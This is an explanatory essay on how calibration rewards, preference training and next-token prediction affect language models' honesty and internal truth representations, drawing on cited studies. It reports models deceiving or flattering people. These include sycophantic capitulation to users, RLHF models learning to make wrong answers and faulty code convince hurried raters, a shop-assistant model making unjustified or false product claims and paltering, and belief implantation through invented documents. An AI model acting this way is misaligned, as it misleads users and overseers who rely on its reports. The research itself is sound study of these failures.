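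Longer answers are harder to judge because each claim can pass the threshold while the answer as a whole does not. Suppose a short biography contains ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. Every claim passes a threshold of 0.9, but the chance that the whole biography is correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A grader who marks the biography wrong for a single error would want the model to leave most of it out. If the grader scores each claim separately, the model can include all ten, despite the roughly 40% chance that at least one is false. The same puzzle arises when an author asserts every claim in a book but admits in the preface that some must be mistaken, which raises the question of whether the author is entitled to assert them all.

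On most subjects, a high chance of being right seems necessary for a flat assertion, but not sufficient. Speakers who fall short of it can hedge instead of staying silent. Someone who could not assert a date outright may properly say, "It was probably in 1912, but I'd check." A scheme with only the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" has no place for that answer.

### Rewarding honest confidence

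Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to state a probability with each answer. They used a *proper scoring rule*, which is a way of scoring probabilities that gives a forecaster the best average score for reporting the true chance. If the model states confidence q, its reward is

1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

The squared terms are the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used for forecasts. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

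p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p, where the score is p². A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if it states 60%, 0.20 if it states 100% and 0 if it states 0%. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both the point for a correct answer and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Some other proper scoring rules favor deliberately wrong answers even when combined with a point for being right. With the logarithmic score, a model that gives an answer with an even chance of being right and states 50% confidence averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

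Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small base model, on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They compared its accuracy and calibration error with those of the same model trained on a right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and the proportion of answers that are right, so 0 is perfect.

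| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward almost removed calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On the other tests it did much better than the right-or-wrong reward, which had made calibration worse than in the base model, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 percentage points. On unfamiliar questions, the model also gave incompatible answers on different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100% and so could not all be justified.

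The improvement came mainly from the reward. When the researchers asked the model with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on familiar questions fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the other model to skip that reasoning, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the first model's. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

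A model trained in this way never gains by staying silent, because even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns a small reward on average. The reward trains the model to give a number for how strong its evidence is, and the user decides whether that number is high enough to rely on the answer. This avoids fixing a threshold in advance, provided that the user reads the number and can trust it on the question at hand.

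### Do better habits carry over?

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* covers a wider group of habits. It lists seven ways a model can fail to seek the truth, including hiding confusion, parroting common wisdom and favouring its earlier beliefs. It reports promising measures for six of these, and experiments that trained models to improve on some of them. Training on one measure was useless or harmful on the others about half the time, and none of the training improved accuracy on questions about future events.

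Training a model directly on forecasting, with the Brier score as the reward, did work. The model's stated probabilities became more accurate, and it got better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. It also became somewhat less inclined to avoid unpopular conclusions, one of the few improvements that transferred. The paper describes the study as preliminary. Poor transfer is also less surprising here than between two sets of factual questions, since a model could state its confidence honestly and still have nothing original to say.

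So a model's honest probabilities in one field are weak evidence that it is honest in general. Models also differ widely in how readily they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify invented species of microbe, with an explicit option to answer "NA". Overall, 33.6% of replies gave a classification anyway, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest model of that generation, had the lowest rate, so a model does not have to be large to abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer and the prompt offers that option.

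### What leading models do now

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. The result is scaled from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though the current version drops questions that had become too easy.

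Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so its score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong. When it doesn't give a right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of abstaining. With the same answers and a penalty of 9, it would score 79 − 108 = −29, which is worse than if it had abstained on every question. It might abstain more if the questions stated that penalty.

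By contrast, Gemini 4 has the lowest rate of wrong answers, at 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. A low rate alone doesn't make a model more useful, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

These scores measure whether a model answers, but users also need to know how it words uncertain answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models with publicly available weights. They asked each question once in full and once without naming its subject, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Some of the shortened questions still contained useful clues, but often they gave too little information to justify an unqualified answer.

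The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the questions with missing information and answered the rest. They got 52.0% of those answers wrong, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. In only 27 of their 471 answers did they mention the missing information or state what they had assumed.

Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Nearly all of these were plain statements or contained weaker qualifiers such as "likely", and only 2.1% of all wrong answers used words like "definitely". The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but their wording barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.56, where 0.5 is chance).

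One would expect this pattern from training that gives no credit for admitting doubt, though the study didn't examine how developers had trained these models. A hedge gave readers some warning, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, but 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong too, so readers could take little reassurance from a missing hedge.

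## What does preference training reward?

Scoring schemes like these need a known right answer. Most questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether a rash needs a doctor or what a contract commits them to, have no answer key. Developers therefore also ask raters which of two answers they prefer. A rater can notice faults that no key would cover, like a missing warning, but can also overlook a falsehood or dislike a hedge.

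### From comparisons to a reward

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a number r, its reward, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)].

The odds that raters prefer A to B are then exp(r_A − r_B). If they prefer A 70% of the time, A's reward is higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The reward model learns to predict such comparisons and can score answers that no rater has seen.

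Predictions of which answer raters will prefer depend only on the difference between the answers' rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. The reward therefore measures how an answer compares with other answers, not whether it is good enough to give. Assertibility is a minimum standard, and when two answers both fail it because they are baseless, training still favours whichever one raters like more.

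The language model then learns to earn reward without moving too far from its earlier behaviour, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) For a given prompt, let π_old(y) be the old model's probability of answer y, and π(y) the new model's. The objective to maximise is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_old(y)].

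The second sum is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, and β sets the price of moving away. To find the best model, define

π*(y) = π_old(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π*(y)].

Z does not depend on the new model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Under π*, the probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), with the results rescaled to sum to 1. The most common method of training on preference pairs without a reward model has the same optimum.

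Neither formula contains a term for truth. Whether an answer is true affects its reward only through what raters can detect.

### What raters can and can't check

Suppose a model answers a question about a medicine with a confident false answer 25% of the time and a hedged true one 75% of the time. Raters who cannot check the facts prefer the confident answer in 70% of comparisons. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the false answer by exp(0.847/0.5), or 5.44. The odds were 1 to 3, so they become 1.81 to 1, and the model now gives the false answer about 64% of the time.

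Suppose the raters can check the answers and prefer the true one in 90% of comparisons. Training then divides the odds of the false answer by 81, and the false answer's share falls to 0.4%. The table shows this share for other values of β.

| β | Raters cannot check | Raters can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | Almost 0% |

A model trained by next-token prediction on the answers that the first group of raters chose would give the false answer 70% of the time, because this training reproduces frequencies. Preference training on the same choices can make the model give the false answer almost every time. This amplification can also favour accuracy. If a fraction c of the raters can check the answers, the false answer wins 0.7 − 0.6c of all comparisons. This is less than half once c is above one third, so in this example a well-informed minority is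 enough to turn the training against the false answer.

### Confident wording

Real raters seem to miss errors in confident prose. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 and another to mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

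The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or as if unfamiliar with the topic, and themselves checked samples of the answers for factual errors. Crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Leaving refusals aside, the cautious answers contained fewer errors than ordinary answers, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they contained more.

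Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the two models differ in other ways.

If raters take a hedge as a sign of error, training will discourage hedging even where the evidence calls for it. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that the assertiveness of explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4o was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty, and that the explanations sounded far too sure when that certainty was low. This mismatch fits the crowdworkers' preferences, but the comparison did not isolate preference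 training as the cause.

### Agreeing with the user

Raters may also reward *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user questioned correct answers, for example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether raters encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then used these features to predict which answer the rater chose, and was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, but raters also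 favoured truthful answers.

No feature changed the chance of winning a comparison by more than about six percentage points. Even an effect this small can matter after training. If an answer wins 56% of comparisons, training with a β of 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 11.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers were judging answers to somebody else, so they were not rewarding agreement with their own stated beliefs,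 and they seem not to have known which answer was right.

Another test used a model instructed to be sycophantic. It wrote 4,096 answers to each question, and a reward model picked the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred truthful answers. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

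Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models, from base models to released ones. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the base models shifted towards B. They also gave more weight to a professor's claim than to that of a stranger who was usually wrong. Next-token training would reward this, because experts' claims in a text help to predict what follows.

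The tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged appeared only after further training. The researchers let a model answer correctly and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers. The further-trained models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user instead proposed a wrong alternative, the further-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, depending on the model.

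A user's objection can be evidence, so a good speaker might reasonably withdraw a shaky answer. But when the user named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firm answers nearly as readily as shaky ones, which suggests that they were complying rather than weighing evidence. In the Tülu 3 family, capitulation to a bare objection was highest after supervised finetuning, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo-2 family, capitulation rose at every training stage. The effect of preference training therefore depends on developers' data and methods.

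These studies count changed answers. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) objects that research on sycophancy does not examine whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. This objection matters for whether models flatter people, but less for whether users get correct answers.

### Convincing without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program.

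The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters tended to rely on a few simple tests. The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

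| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the reward in the first row, people did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become careless.

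The models had become better at making wrong answers look right. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people were likely to run. One faulty program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for correctness. These models became more accurate, and people accepted far fewer of their wrong answers than after the original training. The problem therefore came from the gap between what the original reward measured and what was correct, not from the optimisation method. The study used models with 7 billion parameters and hurried raters, so its percentages may not apply to other models or to raters who take more time.

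### Why confidence stops matching accuracy

Training after the base stage also puts a model's top answer further ahead of the runner-up. Yao and colleagues measured this lead in log-odds on multiple-choice questions and found that the training multiplied it by between two and twenty. In the released models, the median probability of the top answer on a broad knowledge test was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above the models' accuracy. Yao and colleagues did not measure calibration directly, but earlier reports, including OpenAI's on GPT-4, had found that training after the base stage damages it.

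The formula for the optimum shows how this can happen even when graders make no mistakes. Suppose a calibrated base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40% on a large group of questions that it cannot tell apart, so A is right on 60% of them. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, A's average reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, which raises its probability from 60% to 92% even though A is still right on only 60% of the questions.

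Before preference training, the probability a model assigns to a token is a forecast of what comes next. Preference training makes that probability part of a strategy for earning reward, and it no longer indicates how strong the model's evidence is. Developers can avoid much of this by rewarding accurate statements of confidence, as Damani and colleagues did, but an ordinary preference reward has no term for that accuracy.

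### The marketplace experiment

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, applied Frankfurt's idea of speech without concern for truth to a model that works as a shop assistant. A customer can see the prices of three products, but only the assistant has the list of their features. The customer asks which product has a certain feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers expanded an original set of 1,200 scenarios to 3,600 by varying whether the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left this information out.

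The study compared two small models from Meta before and after RLHF that rewarded them for customers' immediate satisfaction. A separate language model classified what each reply claimed. The table shows how often the models claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the list contained | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
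| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

If the list doesn't mention the screen, the assistant's claim that it is OLED is unjustified but may be true by luck. If the list rules out an OLED screen, the claim is both unjustified and false. When the feature was unknown, the share of Llama-3-8b's replies that treated it as uncertain fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

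Training also increased *paltering*, which means misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. A test that checked only whether each sentence was true would miss paltering. After training, it was the most harmful of the four misleading habits the researchers studied, measured by how much worse customers' choices were when it occurred.

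To measure indifference to truth, Liang and colleagues introduced the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q)).

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true, from 0 to 1, and whether the model claims it is true. μ₁ is the average belief for the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. Systematic lying also gives a low index, since a liar's claims depend on beliefs. In the marketplace, the index rose from 0.379 to 0.665 after training.

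A model's index can rise because it has lowered its standard of evidence, without it becoming more indifferent. Suppose its beliefs about ten products are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If it claims the feature whenever its belief is above 0.5, its index is 0.13. If it does so whenever its belief is above 0.1, its index is 0.48, although every claim still depends on its belief. A lower standard can't easily explain the whole result, because Llama-3-8b also claimed the feature in 67.9% of cases where its list ruled it out.

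The researchers also report indices of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on another set of scenarios, though the correlations printed beside them appear to be ten times too large. All of these scenarios contained bad news about a product, so beliefs should have varied little, which by itself makes a strong correlation unlikely.

### Has the model lost track of the truth?

Liang and colleagues conclude that the trained model has become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. The table partly supports this conclusion. After training, Llama-3-8b still claimed a feature more often when its list included the feature than when the list ruled it out, so the information affected its replies.

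Their main evidence is weaker. They estimated belief by asking the model a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of the first token of its response. That probability is another output of the model, not a direct view of what it represents. The training rewarded conversations with customers, and may have changed the model's sales talk without changing how it answers multiple-choice questions. If so, the experiment shows that the model behaves differently in two formats, and treating its answers in one of them as its beliefs requires further argument. Such probabilities can also become more extreme without any change in the evidence, as the example with answers A and B showed.

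The facts were also in the prompt, so keeping track of them required little more than reading a list. The result might be different for facts that a model has to recall from its training corpus. When the list left the feature out, the model had no information about it to withhold, so its unjustified claims are better described as a failure to admit ignorance. These claims increased most in that case. Whether later training changes how a model represents truth internally is a separate question that requires looking at its activations.

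The size of the effect probably depends heavily on the set-up. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were rewarded for customers' immediate satisfaction. On a test covering 100 kinds of assistant, the four misleading habits became about 8% to 10% more frequent, compared with 27% to 58% in the marketplace.

### When approval favours accuracy

If the problem in the shop arose because customers gave their ratings too early, later ratings should help, since a customer who has unpacked the television can see whether the screen is OLED. The researchers' project page, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reports that simulating the outcome of a conversation before collecting feedback greatly reduced the problem.

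Raters can also often recognise common misconceptions, and later training has helped chat models avoid them. The preference data that rewarded agreement with the user also rewarded truthfulness. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose among an ordinary model's answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, or combining several raters' judgements carefully.

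Better-informed raters bring approval closer to truth, but not always closer to assertibility. They judge answers by whether they are correct, so they will mark down a well-supported falsehood and approve a lucky guess.

### Is approval closer to assertibility?

Training on raters' approval has an important advantage over training on the frequency of text. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting the brain myth in a forum post, but a rater can prefer the correct answer however the user phrases the question. Raters also often prefer a correction that gives reasons, and being able to give reasons is part of what entitles a speaker to make a claim.

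But this advantage depends on raters being able to tell good reasons from invented ones and accepting "I don't know" when it is the proper answer. If they do both, what they approve is closer to what is assertible than what people happen to say is; otherwise, it can be further away. In the marketplace, the only assertible reply about an unlisted feature was that the assistant did not know, and training for satisfaction nearly eliminated that reply. A model that only imitated human shop assistants would admit ignorance about as often as they do, whereas preference training can remove such admissions almost entirely, even if 30% of raters prefer them.

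## Why would a text predictor come to represent truth?

Language models often develop a truth direction, even though next-token training has no term for truth. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, a linear classifier separated true statements about the languages people speak from false ones with over 95% accuracy at every middle and late layer. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports this result and suggests that working out whether a text is truthful helps a model predict the rest of it. The truth direction would then be a by-product of training.

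### False claims in the same document

Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can assign the second a higher probability and so lower its loss. Ravfogel and colleagues use the term *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* for the general idea that true statements tend to appear alongside other true ones, and false statements alongside other false ones.

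To check it, they used the annotated articles of *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which label each event as certain, possible or certainly false. Without the uncertain cases, there were 71,274 mentions of events in 2,913 articles, and 2.09% of the mentions were certainly false. If the false mentions were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.00090, about twice as high.

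This is weaker support than it seems. Li and colleagues told annotators to judge events only from the text, so an event is "certainly false" when the article itself indicates that it did not happen. In "The army did not attack", the attack is a certainly false event, but the sentence may well be true. The count shows that denials cluster, as they would in an article about a cancelled tour. It doesn't measure whether false assertions cluster too, though they probably do, since some websites are much less reliable than others.

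### Truthful and untruthful personas

Andreas showed that a model can infer an author's beliefs, whether or not they are true. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that reliable writers resemble one another. A health agency and a national newspaper, for example, share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model could group such writers into a truthful *persona* and use that persona on topics where it has read only a few of them.

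They tested this on Alpaca, a model finetuned to follow instructions. A probe that read only the question from TruthfulQA predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful somewhat better than chance, so the model had picked up a relevant cue before it began to answer. The cue may have been the question's style or a false assumption in it. The researchers then finetuned Alpaca on some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The table shows how often its answers were truthful, according to an automatic judge and to the researchers.

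| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, researchers | Other misconceptions, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Since knowing about blood types doesn't help with questions about the climate, the model must have learned something more general than the facts. But part of what it learned could be a habit of contradicting the question, because "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On the separate set of misconceptions, truthful answers helped by only five percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

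Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on equations from artificial agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as adding and subtracting. In one version, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. The model then predicted truthful answers from a truthful agent even for an operator that agent had not used in the training data. In another version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, and the model no longer generalised this way. It even predicted false answers from the most truthful of the new agents, because that agent most resembled one that used the false meaning of the operator being tested.

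However, the researchers had decided at random which meaning of each operator to call true. Calling the other meaning true would not have changed any of the equations, so the model learned that there were two groups but can't have learned which one was right. For a model to single out the truthful group, truth and falsehood must affect the text differently.

### What knowing the source is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues build in such a difference by making truths consistent and errors random. Their training examples have the form x, y, x′, y′, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). A hidden truth bit is 1 with probability ρ. When it is 1, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the whole set of attributes.

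Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute but ignores the first pair when predicting y′. If there are very many attributes, its best forecast gives the correct one a probability of ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ over the others. A model that can read the truth bit does better. When the bit is 1, it can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 instead of ρ, which saves log₂(1/ρ) bits. When the bit is 0, it can spread all its probability over the attributes instead of only 1 − ρ, which saves log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits. The average saving is

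H₂(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ)),

which is the binary entropy of ρ.

| ρ | Saving when the bit is 1 | Saving when the bit is 0 | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |

These figures assume unlimited attributes, but with 512 the average savings for the first two rows are still 0.99 and 0.47 bits. The gain is greatest when true and random sequences are equally common. At ρ = 0.9, most of the gain comes from the rare random sequences, where the model saves bits by *lowering* the probability of the correct answer. Next-token training thus rewards a model for telling truth from falsehood partly because this lets it stop predicting the truth when the source is unreliable.

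### How a match cancels out

The truth bit is not part of the text, so the model has to infer it by comparing the attribute it reads with the one it recalls. In a very small transformer (the standard design for language models), this takes one layer. The layer's attention mechanism combines information from earlier tokens into a single vector. After training, reading "France" adds the recalled answer, "Paris", to this vector and subtracts "France". Reading "Paris" adds the subject it belongs to, "France", and subtracts "Paris". Together, a subject x and an attribute y contribute

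−α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y).

Here e marks the entries for tokens the model reads, u marks the entries for tokens it may predict, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. The four coefficients are positive. When all four equal 1, the terms for "France, Paris" sum to zero, while those for "France, Tokyo" sum to −France + Japan + Paris − Tokyo, which has a squared length of 4. In general, a mismatch adds 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ to the squared length.

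The model then *normalises* the vector, dividing it by its length. Suppose the rest of the vector has two entries of 1, one of which always marks the token's position. For "France, Paris", the length is √2, so the marker becomes 1/√2, or 0.71. For "France, Tokyo", the length is √6, so the marker becomes 1/√6, or 0.41. A probe can therefore separate true pairs from false ones using the marker alone, even though the marker is there only to record position.

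Without normalisation, no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones. Each word contributes the same vector whichever word it is paired with, so the vectors for "France, Paris" and "Japan, Tokyo" have the same sum as those for "France, Tokyo" and "Japan, Paris". A linear probe's scores for the two true pairs would therefore have the same sum as its scores for the two false pairs, and it could not put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

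Normalisation also changes the next prediction. When the model reaches "Japan", its vector contains the recalled answer, "Tokyo". If the first pair matched, the vector is shorter, so dividing by its length gives "Tokyo" a higher score. If the first pair did not match, "Tokyo" scores lower and "Paris", left over from the mismatch, competes with it. The model is then less confident, as it should be when the attributes are random.

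### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained all parts of a one-layer model on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99. It memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches, and at first predicted them with near certainty even in random sequences. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the model's confidence in random sequences fell at about the same time. This order makes sense, since a model can't detect a mismatch until it has learned the correct attributes to compare the text with. The direction took longer to appear when errors were rarer, but still appeared at ρ = 0.999. When every sequence was true, it never appeared in this model.

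Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences that were both true or both false showed the same order. Each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't explain why one direction in a large model can cover many subjects.

The researchers looked for evidence from ordinary training in saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on open web data. They gave it a statement to complete after a context of either true or false statements. The table shows how often the model's top choice was the correct word, how much more uncertain its predictions were (measured by entropy) after a false context than after a true one, and how well a linear probe distinguished the two kinds of context.

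| Training steps | Correct word | Extra uncertainty after a false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Recall rose fastest early on, while the extra uncertainty kept growing after recall had nearly levelled off. But the phases overlapped, since the probe was already improving while the model was still learning facts. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation creates it. The one-layer model therefore shows how a truth direction *could* arise from next-token training, but large models probably develop one in some other way.

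The hypothesis also predicts that a model will give false sentences a higher probability after other false sentences. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. But false sentences about well-known facts are also unusual, and any unusual text might make a model's predictions less confident.

### When most people repeat the falsehood

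For the one-layer model, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. If the model were trained on text by people who mostly repeat the same myth, it would store the myth as the correct answer and register a mismatch whenever someone corrected it.

The persona account can give a different prediction. Take the earlier example of the brain myth, but with 100 encyclopedia-like documents and 900 forum posts. If 95% of the encyclopedia-like documents and 30% of the forum posts contain the correct claim, and the rest contain the myth, then the correct claim appears in 365 documents and the myth in 635. A model that stores the most common answer stores the myth. But encyclopedia-like documents make up 26% of the documents with the correct claim (95 of 365) and only 0.8% of those with the myth (5 of 635). If the truth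 direction depends on which writers make a claim, the correct claim could fall on the true side even though most documents contradict it.

This works only if something else marks those writers as reliable, such as agreement on facts that few people get wrong. If careful writers share a mistake, both accounts predict that the model will group it with true statements. Krestnikov's models mostly showed no preference for correct solutions over consistent false rules, which suggests that training itself does little to correct such mistakes.

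*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), another study of real models, argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. For one kind of false answer, which arises mostly for popular subjects, models represented the subject about as strongly as they did for correct answers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) says that truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth.

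### Can an experiment tell truth from consensus?

The most direct test is to change what the texts say. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Standard truth probes, trained on unrelated general knowledge, then mostly classified the invented claim as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

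So the probes' outputs agreed with the new documents unless a claim clashed with much of what the model had already learned, as one would expect if probes measure agreement with stored text. A stricter method did find a difference. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the false claims in subjects that were not in their training data, but missed most of the plausible false claims about recent events. Their successes may also have depended on a quirk of the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

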